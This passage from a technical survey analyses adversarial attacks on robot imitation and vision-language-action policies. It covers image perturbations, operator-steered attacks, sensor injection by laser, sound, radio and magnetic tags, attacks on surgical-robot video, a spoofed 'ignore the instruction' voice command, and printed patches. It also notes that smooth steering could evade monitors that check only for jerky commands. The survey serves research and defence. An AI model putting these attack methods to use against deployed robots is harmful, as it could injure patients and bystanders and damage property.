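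Success rates on the three tasks that need precision or many steps collapsed under every optimised attack. Lift withstood most of the attacks, presumably because a cube can be picked up with an imprecise grip. The exception was the per-image targeted attack, which pushed the robot towards the same extreme movement at every step. This probably did more damage because a constant push accumulates, like the constant bias in the ball example, whereas untargeted errors can point left at one moment and right at the next and so partly cancel. The universal targeted attack had the same aim, but Lift still succeeded 94% of the time, apparently because one fixed pattern could not force that movement on enough different images.

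Small differences in these tables mean little. Chen and colleagues ran the untargeted per-image attack on Lift three times with almost identical settings and obtained 62%, 66% and 68%. With 50 runs, the standard error is about seven percentage points. Changing the budget has a much larger effect. The policy succeeded in every run at 0.01 and in 32% of runs at 0.05.

### Why denoising doesn't remove the error

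One might expect a process designed to remove noise to repair a slightly wrong action as well. A simplified model shows why it doesn't. Let $m(o)$ be the action that the policy associates with image $o$, and suppose each round moves the current action a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards it. After $K$ rounds,

$$a_0=(1-\beta)^K a_K+\big[1-(1-\beta)^K\big]\,m(o+\delta)$$

With $\beta=0.3$ and ten rounds, only 3% of the starting noise remains, and the other 97% of the result is $m(o+\delta)$, the action suggested by the altered image. Denoising removes the randomness of the starting point but cannot detect that this action is wrong, and extra rounds only bring the result closer to it.

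*Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a diffusion policy on Push-T with different numbers of rounds. The attack shifted the movement by an average of 140 pixels with three rounds and 152 pixels with 20.

Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness to the image encoder, the part of the network that condenses an image into a list of numbers before denoising begins. They compared these lists for 1,000 training images with and without an attack. Successful attacks changed the lists much more than random noise did. This is good evidence that the encoder amplifies small, well-chosen changes. It doesn't prove that the rest of the network is robust, since an image attack can affect the denoising network only through the encoder. Testing the denoising network separately would require making small changes directly to the encoder's output and checking whether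 the actions stayed correct.

### Comparing five types of policy

Kalra and colleagues attacked five types of policy on the Lift, Can and Square tasks, using universal perturbations with the same budget of 0.0625. Each result came from 150 runs. White-box attacks reduced average task success by at least 65%. The diffusion policy's success rate fell from 100% to 47% on Lift and from 97% to zero on Can.

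This agrees with Chen and colleagues' result at about half the budget, where success stayed at 80% on Lift and dropped to 10% on Can. The two results are not fully independent, because both groups attacked diffusion policies from the same public release. They confirm that the attack works on those networks, but separately trained ones might behave differently.

It is harder to say which type of policy is the most robust. In the earlier version of their paper, Kalra and colleagues concluded that implicit and diffusion policies seemed more robust than the others. The results on Can and Square can't support this for the implicit policy, because it almost never succeeded on either task even without an attack. Relative reductions don't help either, since they reach 100% as soon as the few successful runs fail. The earlier version lists reductions of 100% for the implicit policy on both tasks,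 with a warning about its low initial success rate.

On Lift the implicit policy did have something to lose, and the ranking there depends on the attack. The earlier version has results for both kinds:

| Policy on Lift | No attack | Universal perturbation | Per-image PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regression | 100% | 0% | 48% |
| Recurrent mixture | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Implicit | 95% | 64% | 21% |
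| Diffusion | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| VQ-BeT | 100% | 0% | 8% |

The implicit policy was the most robust to the universal perturbation, but direct regression withstood the per-image attack better than the implicit and diffusion policies did. Kalra and colleagues attributed the apparent robustness of implicit and diffusion policies to the randomness in how they choose actions. But the recurrent policy also samples its actions at random, and it failed in every run under both attacks. Kalra and colleagues called VQ-BeT the most susceptible policy and suspected that its discrete codes make its behaviour change abruptly. Under the per-image attack, however, the recurrent policy did worse than VQ-BeT on both Lift and Push-T.

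The direct regression results also show that the per-image attack is weaker than it could be. An attacker who can choose a new change for each image could apply the universal perturbation every time, so with equal budgets the best per-image attack must be at least as damaging. In the table, however, the policy still succeeds 48% of the time under the per-image attack and never under the universal perturbation. The per-image search raised the loss at each moment but missed a simpler way to make the task fail. Zhang, Chen and colleagues described the same gap in reinforcement learning between maximising the immediate error and planning several steps ahead.

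The two versions of the paper also give different figures for the diffusion policy on Lift under a universal white-box attack, zero in the earlier version and 47% in the current one. The details of the attack evidently matter as much as the type of policy, and the data don't support a firm ranking of policy types.

In the earlier version, the diffusion policy also withstood a universal perturbation on Lift better when it carried out more of each planned action chunk before taking a new image. The researchers suggest that the policy then uses the altered image less often, which leaves fewer chances for errors to compound. This matches the theoretical result that executing a chunk stops a policy from feeding its own errors back into the system. It is also consistent with the ball example, in which long chunks made a single false reading more harmful, because a universal perturbation corrupts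 every image and taking images more often therefore gives the robot no accurate view with which to correct itself.

### Attacks prepared on a different policy

Kalra and colleagues also applied perturbations computed on one policy to another. In the current version of the paper, these black-box attacks reduced success by up to 88% on Lift, 99% on Can and 100% on Square. These figures are relative reductions for the worst combination of source and target policy, and large reductions are easy to reach on the two harder tasks because the implicit policy has a low success rate.

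By contrast, the diffusion policy on Lift still succeeded 97% of the time when the researchers prepared the perturbation on a separately trained copy of the same design, compared with 47% when they used the target's own weights. For this policy and task, the perturbation was specific to one set of weights, so keeping the weights secret would have prevented most of the damage.

Transfer results also need a comparison with random noise, because a policy may fail under any disturbance of the same size. In the earlier version, for example, random noise alone reduced the recurrent policy's success on Lift from 100% to 84%. The following table, calculated from the transfer results in that version, compares the most damaging perturbation from another type of policy with random noise and with the policy's own perturbation. The noise had a standard deviation equal to the budget.

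| Target policy | Lift: random noise | Lift: worst transfer | Lift: own | Push-T: random noise | Push-T: worst transfer | Push-T: own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regression | 96% | 82% | 0% | 60% | 14% | 10% |
| Recurrent mixture | 84% | 0% | 0% | 61% | 8% | 9% |
| Implicit | 80% | 72% | 64% | 64% | 24% | 14% |
| Diffusion | 100% | 100% | 0% | 82% | 61% | 14% |
| VQ-BeT | 98% | 94% | 0% | 55% | 17% | 8% |

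On Lift, perturbations made for other policies did serious damage only to the recurrent policy, and its drop from 84% to zero is far more than its sensitivity to noise explains. On Push-T, four of the five policies did almost as badly with a perturbation made for another policy as with their own. The diffusion policy was again the exception. A less precise attack may be enough on Push-T because the task requires continuous contact with the block, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

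These policies all use a ResNet-18 encoder. Switching to the larger ResNet-50 gave partial protection against perturbations prepared on ResNet-18. On Lift, the diffusion policy and VQ-BeT were almost unharmed, at 100% and 98%, but the recurrent policy dropped to 25%. On Push-T, every ResNet-50 policy lost performance. The diffusion policy fell from 78% to 54%, and direct regression fell from 62% to 20%.

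Perturbations carried over between tasks to some extent. Those prepared on Lift halved direct regression's success on Can but left VQ-BeT's unchanged. On Square, direct regression improved by 40%. Kalra and colleagues suggest that this could be due to chance, or that a little noise can free a robot that has got stuck.

### Flow-matching policies

Flow-matching policies also refine an action over several steps, following a velocity that the network computes from the image and the current state of the action:

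$$a_{k+1}=a_k+\Delta\tau\;v_\theta(a_k,\tau_k,o+\delta)$$

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked π0.5, a VLA from the same family as π0. With only five steps per action chunk, tracing the gradient through the whole process is affordable. They recalculated the perturbation each time the robot planned, and tested whether it helps to attack the intermediate velocities as well as the final actions. In simplified form, the search maximises

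$$\sum_h \omega_h\,\big\|a_h^{\text{adv}}-a_h^{\text{clean}}\big\|+\lambda\sum_k \tfrac{1}{K}\,\big\|v_k^{\text{adv}}-v_k^{\text{clean}}\big\|$$

where $h$ runs over the actions that the robot will carry out before it plans again. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives an ordinary attack on the final actions with the same number of search steps. The table lists how many percentage points of success each version removed on three tasks from the LIBERO Spatial suite:

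| Budget | Task | Final actions only | With velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 1 | 98 | 98 |
| 2/255 | 1 | 87 | 91 |
| 1/255 | 1 | 17 | 38 |
| 2/255 | 2 | 22 | 35 |
| 2/255 | 3 | 43 | 47 |
| 1/255 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/255 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The largest of these budgets, 3/255 or about 0.012, is less than a fifth of the one in the five-policy comparison, yet it made π0.5 fail almost every attempt at task 1. Large-scale pretraining and iterative action generation evidently don't protect a policy from a white-box attack. The effect varies strongly between tasks even for the same network. At 2/255, the stronger attack lowered the success rate by 91 points on task 1 but only 35 on task 2.

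Adding the velocity term moved the actions further from their normal values in 25 of 26 paired comparisons on task 1. Its effect on task failure is less certain. The individual results at 1/255 are all multiples of one fifth, which implies five trials per seed, although the paper states three. If there were five, the difference between 38 and 17 points is the difference between 15 and seven extra failures in 40 trials. The four-point differences on tasks 1 and 3 at 2/255 could easily be due to chance. Pan and colleagues also excluded seeds in which the unattacked policy succeeded less than 80% of the time, so their results describe conditions where the policy normally works well.

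In their control experiments, random noise did no damage at 3/255, as expected, but neither did another gradient-based method, which penalised the overall size of the change and so never used enough of the budget. In earlier trials with larger budgets, an attack with three search steps instead of 40 removed only about seven points. An evaluator who had tried only these weaker attacks would have called the policy robust. *DRIFT* (2026) has since used the velocity idea to optimise a small patch over the gripper instead of changing the full image.

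### Steering a robot while it works

In all the experiments above, the attacker aimed to cause failure or a single wrong movement. Chen and colleagues pulled a diffusion policy's actions to within about 5 cm of a chosen point in the Can task, with a perturbation budget of 0.06. Yin and colleagues went further by letting a person steer the robot continuously. They prepared four perturbations in advance, each biasing the robot's movement in one direction. An operator watched the robot and switched between them, or turned them off, as it moved.

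Four researchers acted as operators on Push-T, a simulated drone delivery, simulated indoor navigation and a real wheeled robot. They reached the attacker's goal in all 40 trials on each task. The policies used either diffusion or flow matching.

On the simulated indoor task, the perturbations shifted the planned movement in the intended direction only 66–70% of the time, yet the operators never failed. When a perturbation worked badly, the operator saw the robot drift and chose another, using feedback to correct errors as a policy normally does. When Yin and colleagues kept a single perturbation on throughout a Push-T run, the robot drifted much further off course than it did under an operator's control.

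They also tried the more obvious method of moving the goal in the policy's input, recording the resulting actions and searching for a perturbation that reproduces them. It failed in all 160 trials. The Push-T policy had learned to reach only one goal and produced nearly the same actions wherever the researchers moved the target, so the attacker had no correct behaviour to copy. A directional bias doesn't require a policy that has learned how to reach the new goal, because the operator supplies that knowledge.

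The robot's movements stay smooth during such an attack, so a monitor that checks only for jerky or impossible commands could miss it. Once the attack stops, the policy receives accurate images again and resumes its normal behaviour, but by then the robot may be somewhere that no demonstration covers. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) describes a related attack on a surgical robot's video that looks like ordinary changes in lighting.

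Yin and colleagues use far less subtle perturbations, which cover a quarter of the image with a budget of about 0.25 within that area and would probably be obvious to anyone watching the video. On Push-T, patterns covering 11% of the image still pushed the movement in the right direction 94% of the time, but operators found it difficult to complete the task with them. The attack requires the policy's weights and a way to insert the pattern into the camera stream, even for the real wheeled robot.

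## Trials on real sensors and video links

The simulated attacks assume that someone can already change the images a policy receives. On a real robot, an attacker could break into the network link, or a computer connected to it, and change individual pixels in each image. They could also disturb the sensor from outside with light, sound or radio waves, which requires no access to the robot's software but gives much coarser control. The interference in the trials below produced stripes, glare and blur, whereas a universal perturbation sets tens of thousands of pixel values separately.

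### Breaking into the data link

Some early evidence comes from remotely operated surgical robots. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) connected an extra computer to the network between a surgeon's console and a Raven II, a research robot with two surgical arms. The robot accepted correctly formatted messages from any sender. After reading a single message, the researchers could take control of the arms. They could also repeatedly trigger the emergency stop, which made the robot unusable.

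These attacks falsified the commands going to the robot. Bonaci and colleagues also described attacks on the video and touch signals coming back, which they expected to be harder to carry out but also harder to notice. They delayed this feedback in some trials but never falsified it. Volunteers adapted to the altered commands within 1 to 1.5 seconds, even when the movements of both arms were inverted. A policy trained only on accurate readings has had no chance to learn this kind of adjustment.

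In the researchers' tests, encryption added about 3 MB of memory use and no noticeable processor load. They expected encryption and authentication to slow video too much, but recommended that robots on public networks at least authenticate every message.

Some robots' data links are still unprotected. NIST's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) records a flaw in LeRobot, an open-source robot learning library, whose policy server and robot client exchanged data without authentication or encryption. The main danger was that an attacker could run code on these machines, but someone with access to the link could presumably also alter observations. *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid robot security, cites a demonstration that SoftBank's Pepper robot transmitted its camera and audio streams unencrypted.

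A secure link doesn't protect against an attacker who changes the data before it is sent. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) describes an attacker who runs code alongside the robot's own software and alters camera images or joint readings before the security layer processes them. The receiver then gets false data that passes every authentication check.

### Disturbing a sensor from outside

Wires and circuits in a camera can act as accidental antennas. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), carefully tuned radio signals produced rainbow-coloured strips in the images. Earlier studies found that a camera's built-in image processing, which normally reduces noise, couldn't remove such interference. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) notes that existing standards for electromagnetic interference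 are designed for accidental disturbances and don't stop deliberate ones. The effect of an attack varies with the equipment and surroundings, which should make it hard for an attacker to produce an exact image.

The gyroscopes and accelerometers that measure a robot's motion contain tiny moving parts, and sound at the resonant frequency of these parts makes the sensors report motion that isn't happening. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), the first attacks only disabled drones, because the false rotation swung between positive and negative. Later attackers suppressed the negative half, so the error built up in one direction. *Light Commands* (2020), which used lasers to inject voice commands into microphones, cites earlier work that used sound to control an accelerometer's output precisely.

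Small errors in motion readings can make a legged robot fall. The *SoK* survey cites an experiment in which slowly varying errors made an ANYmal C quadruped fall in 87% of trials, even though it had a conventional controller as a fallback.

### Light, sound and radio attacks on VLAs

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, tested eight known sensor attacks on VLAs using their "Real-Sim-Real" method. They recorded the effects of real attacks or took them from earlier papers, converted these effects into changes to images or audio at three strengths, and ran the policies in LIBERO. They then used the parameters from these simulations to attack a real robot arm.

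To simulate a laser shining into the lens, for example, they blended the normal image $I$ with a recorded laser pattern $P$:

$$I'=(1-\alpha)I+\alpha P$$

The weight $\alpha$ was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. All eight were black-box attacks.

The four policies were OpenVLA, π0 and a variant of each. OpenVLA-OFT adds joint readings and extra camera views to OpenVLA's inputs, and π0-fast generates actions as discrete tokens. For the real trials, the researchers fine-tuned the policies on an hour of demonstrations of a Franka arm picking up and placing a block. The arm had two cameras and a microphone, and speech recognition turned spoken instructions into text. The table compares π0's success rates in simulation with the number of successes in ten real trials. The simulated rates cover the four LIBERO suites at the strongest setting. The voice attacks had only one setting.

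| Attack | Effect | π0, simulated | π0, real | π0-fast, real | OpenVLA-OFT, real | OpenVLA, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85–99% | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Laser blinding | Overexposes the image | 24–78% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light projection | Adds a projected picture | 77–98% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Radio colour strips | Corrupts colours in bands | 81–99% | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Radio truncation | Joins pieces of different frames | 45–95% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
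| Laser colour strips | Adds coloured bands | 40–96% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | Misleads the image stabiliser | 31–83% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voice blocking | Drowns out the instruction | 5–28% | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Voice spoofing | Adds a false instruction | 57–92% | 9 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

Lu, Chen and colleagues report strong agreement between simulation and reality. The attacks caused failures in both, but the success rates differ. Under light projection, π0 succeeded at least 77% of the time in every simulated suite but in only one of ten trials on the real robot. The simulated patterns may have been too mild, or the policies may have been more fragile after an hour of fine-tuning on a new task. Simple blending also omits automatic exposure, which the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists among the conditions that physical attacks must work under.

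OpenVLA was the most fragile policy in simulation. The weakest blur reduced its success on the Spatial suite from 85% to 3%, while the other three policies stayed at 94% or higher. Lu, Chen and colleagues attribute the others' robustness to their additional camera views and, for OpenVLA-OFT, also to its joint readings. This is plausible, but the policies also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

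The voice attacks show how much each policy relies on instructions. Blocking the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 98% to 10% in the Goal suite, where all tasks share one scene. In the Object suite, the policy still succeeded 98% of the time, presumably because the scene revealed the task. The spoofed command to ignore the instruction and stay still affected OpenVLA-OFT most, reducing its success rate to 7% or less in every suite, but it hardly changed π0-fast's success rate. A policy may therefore resist false commands only because it relies little on language.

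On the real arm, the attacks led to dropped objects, collisions, grasps of the wrong object and erratic movements.

### Altering a surgical robot's video

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, tested the more precise kind of attack, which assumes access to the video stream. They used the da Vinci Research Kit, a research platform based on the da Vinci surgical robot. In the debridement task, the robot had to pick a piece of foam off soft artificial tissue and put it in a container, as if removing dead tissue from a wound. In the suturing task, it had to insert a needle into an artificial wound.

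An experienced operator provided 80 demonstrations of debridement and 100 of suturing. The researchers then trained a diffusion policy, ACT and π0. Each policy received one colour image and the robot's joint positions, and the attacker could alter only the image.

The disruptive attack was untargeted. The steering attack was targeted and aimed for the normal action $a$ plus a fixed offset $b$, which shifted the joint movements in a chosen direction:

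$$\mathcal L_{\text{disrupt}}=-\|a'-a\|^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{steer}}=\|a'-(a+b)\|^2$$

Here $a'$ is the action under attack, and the attacker minimises the loss in both cases. For each goal, Jin and colleagues tried a universal perturbation, a separate PGD search for every image, and a new method that imitates changes in lighting. The new method uses a small network, trained in advance, to produce a change $\Delta$ for each image $i$ in a single pass. Its training loss is

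$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}+\lambda\,\|i+\Delta-T(i)\|^2$$

where $T(i)$ is the closest version of the image that one can obtain by adjusting only brightness, contrast or gamma. The second term encourages the altered image to look like the same scene under different lighting, but nothing strictly limits the size of the change.

The table gives the number of successes in ten trials:

| Condition | Debridement: ACT | Debridement: diffusion | Debridement: π0 | Suturing: ACT | Suturing: diffusion | Suturing: π0 |
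|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Random noise | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Universal, disruptive | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Per image, disruptive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighting-like, disruptive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal, steering | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Per image, steering | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighting-like, steering | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

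The researchers report an average reduction of 61% across all 620 trials, which also included tests of transfer and defences. This figure is in percentage points, since it corresponds to a fall from 72% to 11% in the main comparison.

Zero successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and the differences between policies under the universal attack could easily be due to chance. The overall result is much more certain, because the robot failed in all 120 trials under the per-image and lighting-like disruptive attacks but succeeded in 43 of 60 without an attack.

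The trials also give some evidence on whether per-image attacks are fast enough to use on a working robot. The PGD search took 84–111 milliseconds per image for ACT, but more than three seconds for π0 and about five for the diffusion policy, which visibly slowed the video. The lighting-like attack took 4–20 milliseconds, and adding a precomputed universal perturbation took 0.1 milliseconds.

### Steering and disruption on the real robot

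A steering attack can ruin a task without moving the robot in the direction the attacker intended. Jin and colleagues measured how far the targeted joint's action shifted in that direction, as a percentage of its normal action. The universal attack on ACT during suturing shifted it by 0.1%, yet every trial failed. The per-image attacks on the diffusion policy and π0 shifted it slightly in the opposite direction in both tasks, and every trial also failed.

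The lighting-like attack steered best, with average shifts of 1.9–4.6% per step in debridement. These shifts are small, but they can add up and move the instrument off course. In suturing they were only 0.2–0.7%, probably because the tissue resisted the movement. These results are much weaker evidence of control than the operator-steered attacks by Yin and colleagues.

Under disruptive attacks, ACT and π0 tended to make sudden movements early in the task that overshot the target. The diffusion policy moved more smoothly, but its errors built up until it missed the foam or held the needle at an angle that could snap it. Jin and colleagues consider suturing more vulnerable because a small error in direction can make the needle hit the bottom of the wound or pierce only one side.

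The random noise had little effect, which suggests that the universal and per-image attacks worked because of their specific patterns. The noise is a less suitable comparison for the lighting-like attack, which often changed images more. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, images altered by that attack scored as low as 0.68, while noisy images scored at least 0.94. The study did not test random lighting changes of the same size.

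Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, shone simulated spotlights on scenes from LIBERO's Spatial suite. The camera records the altered scene correctly, so this is closer to an appearance attack than to a sensor attack. SmolVLA, a small VLA, succeeded 81% of the time in normal light, 15% under randomly chosen spotlights and never under a spotlight optimised for the attack. Most of the drop in success therefore required no optimisation, and part of the effect in the surgical trials may likewise reflect a general sensitivity to lighting.

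All the main surgical attacks used the target policy's weights. When the researchers applied attacks prepared on ACT to π0 during suturing, the lighting-like disruptive attack still worked, but the universal perturbation transferred poorly. Attacks carried over from debridement to suturing had limited effect. Simple defences helped only partly. The experiments used artificial tissue, so they do not show how the policies would behave in a living patient.

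These studies also don't establish how easily someone could break into a surgical video stream, because Bonaci and colleagues took over a command link and Jin and colleagues assumed the attacker already had access to the video.

### How quickly observers noticed

In an informal test, nine students from the same laboratory who had not worked on the project watched recordings of debridement under the three disruptive attacks and pressed a key when they noticed anything unusual. The deviation in the table is the distance from the path the robot took without an attack.

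| Attack | Time until noticed | Deviation from the normal path |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 6.3 s | 11.7 mm |
| Per image | 1.8 s | 12.1 mm |
| Lighting-like | 5.2 s | 43.4 mm |

The students noticed the per-image attack quickly because it slowed the video. With the other two attacks, they tended to respond only after the gripper had drifted off the work area or missed the foam, apparently reacting to the robot's mistakes rather than to the altered images.

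We don't know how surgeons would compare. They have more experience of what a procedure should look like, but these students knew they were looking for anomalies, which probably made them more alert. The paper doesn't mention any unattacked recordings in this test, so we can't tell how often the students would have raised a false alarm. The students also couldn't intervene, so the times don't include the time needed to stop the robot.

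### False force readings

Attacks on touch sensors have produced strong physical effects, but mostly in robots with hand-written controllers. In *GhostTac*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used radio interference to alter the readings of 15 tactile sensors from eight manufacturers. Amplifiers inside the sensors turned the rapidly alternating signal into a steady offset, which could raise or lower the reported force. The interference could also make 13 of the sensors stop working. Using a large antenna up to three metres away, the researchers made a robot hand squeeze a bottle. In further tests, they did this through a window, a wooden door and a wall.

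In *PhantomTac* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a magnetic tag about half a millimetre thick, small enough to hide under a barcode label on the object. Although the tag is part of the scene, this is a sensor attack because the tag is meant to falsify the reading, not to change how the object moves. Some magnetic touch sensors compare neighbouring detectors to cancel out background fields, which are nearly the same at each one. A small magnet close by affects the detectors unequally, so the comparison cancels only part of its field.

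The effect on a simple gripper resembles the constant bias in the ball example. The controller on the researchers' robot arm tightened its grip on a paper box until the measured force was between 1.3 and 2 newtons. If the attacker adds an offset $b$ to the real force $F$, the controller keeps

$$1.3\le F+b\le2.0$$

With $b=-1$, the real force is between 2.3 and 3 newtons, and with $b=1$ it is only 0.3 to 1 newton. In the experiments, the offset was not constant because the tag's effect grew as the gripper approached, but the robot failed in the same ways, crushing the box when the reading was too low and dropping it when the reading was too high. The second attack worked more than 95% of the time when the gripper was within 8 mm of the planned position.

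Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest checking each touch reading against the motor current and joint torques, which should also change when the gripper touches an object, but they report no tests of this defence. In *Phantom Force*, Kong, Zhang and Chau (2026) likewise used radio waves to alter the size and direction of a touch sensor's force readings, and showed in simulation how this would affect a robot.

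Wang and colleagues also fooled a neural network that identified materials by touch, but that network did not control the robot's movements. These experiments don't show whether an imitation policy would compare a false force reading with its camera images or would have learned to rely on force more heavily than a hand-written controller does.

### False joint and position readings

Joint readings can help a policy when its images are false, but an attacker can also target them. *PredVLA* (2026) describes a simulated robot policy with fewer than a million parameters that continually corrects its internal predictions using new observations. Replacing 25% of the joint information in these corrections with data from an unrelated run lowered success by about 50 percentage points on LIBERO's Object suite, but by only four to six points on the Spatial and Goal suites. Replacing half of the visual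 information changed success by less than five points on all three suites. Because the corruption was random and the policy unusual, these results don't show how a deliberate attack would affect a larger VLA.

A policy can also mistake the effects of a false reading for confirmation of it. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained simulated policies on noisy readings of an object's position. Demonstrators move towards the object, so the robot's own position also provides a clue to where the object is. The policies learned to combine the two and gave the reading a weight of

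$$\alpha=\frac{V}{V+s^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the reading's noise and $V$ is the variance of the error in the clue from the robot's own position. If the noise variance is four times $V$, the reading gets a weight of only 0.2.

One might expect this to reduce the effect of an attack to a fifth. But suppose that the robot moves to its estimated position and then uses its own position as the clue for the next estimate. If the attacker shifts every reading by $b$, the error $e$ follows

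$$e_{t+1}=\alpha b+(1-\alpha)e_t$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, the error grows from $0.2b$ after one step to $0.67b$ after five, and eventually reaches $b$. Real policies are more complicated, but in Malili's tests all 15 policies that met the preset conditions reacted to a constant offset more strongly than expected from $\alpha$ alone, and eight followed it fully.

Attacks on conventional robots show how an attacker could hide such errors. Ueda and Blevins (2024), in *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks*, altered data on the link to a real six-joint FANUC arm. The arm followed a scaled, mirrored or sheared version of its intended path, while the error shown to the user was similar to that in a normal run. *Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Encrypted Bilateral Teleoperation System* (2024) studied an encrypted connection between arms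 in Atlanta and Tokyo. The same physics applies whether an arm turns left or right about a vertical axis, so an attacker can mirror both the motor commands and the reported angles without creating a discrepancy.

A camera outside the attacker's control would show the arm on the wrong side. An imitation policy that uses both images and joint readings would then receive conflicting information, and these studies don't test how it would respond. Attackers can also falsify rotation readings at the sensor. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) describes false signals in magnetic encoders, which measure how far or how fast a part turns, and reports that these signals affected a vehicle's stability.

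### False depth readings

Stereo cameras estimate distance by finding the same point in two images and measuring how far its position differs between them. A larger difference means a closer point. In *DoubleStar* (2021), researchers aimed lights at the lenses so that the software matched patches of glare and detected objects that weren't there. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) reports a simpler attack on an Intel RealSense camera, in which a scratched glass cover over one lens changed the depth estimate. The clean view from the other lens didn't provide an independent check because the camera combines both images into a single estimate. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that a printed pattern can also mislead a RealSense camera.

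These experiments measured depth errors, not failures of imitation policies. They matter most for policies that use depth images. A false depth estimate would not affect a policy that receives only colour images, although glare or a scratched lens could still harm it by degrading those images.

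## Experiments with printed patches and textured objects

An attacker who places a pattern in front of a robot needs no access to its data link or sensors, but cannot control individual pixels. The cameras record the pattern from changing distances and angles, in ambient light, and often partly blocked.

Early experiments concerned driving. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, He and colleagues misled cloned driving policies by painting black lines on the roads of a driving simulator. The lines worked well where the car had to turn right and less well where it had to go straight. A car's camera views the road from a fixed height and a fairly constant angle, whereas a robot arm's wrist camera may view the same tabletop from far away, from close up and from the side within a few seconds.

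### What a pattern has to survive

A flat patch viewed at an angle $\varphi$ from the perpendicular looks narrower by a factor of $\cos\varphi$, so at 75° it appears about a quarter of its full width. Distance also changes how an object looks. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained an attack on a wrist camera with the gripper starting 25–80 cm from the attacker's object. Over that range, the object's area in the image changes about tenfold. The camera can make out only coarse shapes from far away, but fine details also matter close up.

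The usual remedy is to optimise the average effect of the pattern over many randomly chosen viewing conditions, a method called expectation over transformation:

$$p^\star=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,\xi}\big[L\big(\pi(C(s,p,\xi))\big)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the colours of the pattern, $s$ is the state of the scene and $\xi$ is the viewing condition. The function $C$ draws the pattern into the camera image, and $L$ measures the damage. A detail that works from only one angle adds little to the average, so the search favours details that work from many angles.

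The attacker needs the gradient of the damage with respect to each printed colour, which ordinary simulators don't provide. Liu and colleagues therefore rendered the patch themselves during optimisation. They projected its four corners into each camera image and filled the area between them by looking up the matching point on the patch for every pixel. Where an object stood in front of the patch, they kept the object's pixels. The colours don't affect the geometry or visibility in a given scene, so each pixel showing the patch is a fixed weighted average of a few patch colours. That makes the gradient easy to compute, even through two cameras at once. They also randomly varied the patch's rotation, brightness and contrast. For the tests, they used the simulator's normal renderer.

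A curved object is harder to draw. Lee and colleagues let the simulator render the scene and used a second, differentiable renderer for the attacker's object alone:

$$I=(1-M)\,I_{\text{sim}}+M\,I_{\text{diff}}$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the object is visible and 0 elsewhere, so gradients reach the object's texture even though the rest of the image comes from an ordinary simulator.

Averaging doesn't help if the pattern leaves the camera's view, so researchers try to keep it in view in different ways. *DRIFT* puts the patch on the gripper, which moves with the wrist camera. Liu and colleagues place theirs under an object that the robot has to approach. Lee and colleagues give an object a texture that draws the robot towards it.

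Many other simulations paste a patch into the image at a chosen position without accounting for the depth of the scene. This resembles a sensor attack on a small region and avoids most of the difficulties just described.

### Action error as the objective

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2025) was the first systematic study of patches against VLAs. Its attacks target the robot's actions directly. The best-known one, UADA, uses the numerical order of OpenVLA's action bins to push the chosen bins as far as possible from the demonstrated ones. Another attacks only the three action components that move the gripper through space, and a targeted version aims for a fixed action.

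In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reran these attacks on OpenVLA with a patch covering 5% of the image. Without a patch, the policy completed 76.5% of LIBERO tasks. A patch of random noise the same size lowered this to 71.7%, and the strongest version of UADA lowered it to zero.

The UADA patterns looked like the robot's gripper, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the attack fits one model and one robot too closely to work on others. That can only be part of the explanation, because all the policies in their simulated transfer tests controlled the same type of arm.

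### Disturbing the internal representation

An attacker who wants to fool several policies can instead target the representations inside the network, which may be more alike across policies than the final actions are. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attack only the encoders. The visual encoder turns an image into vectors $v_1,\dots,v_N$, one for each small region, and the language encoder turns the instruction into vectors $w_1,\dots,w_M$. One part of the objective makes each region's vector unlike the original. The other changes how well the image matches the instruction:

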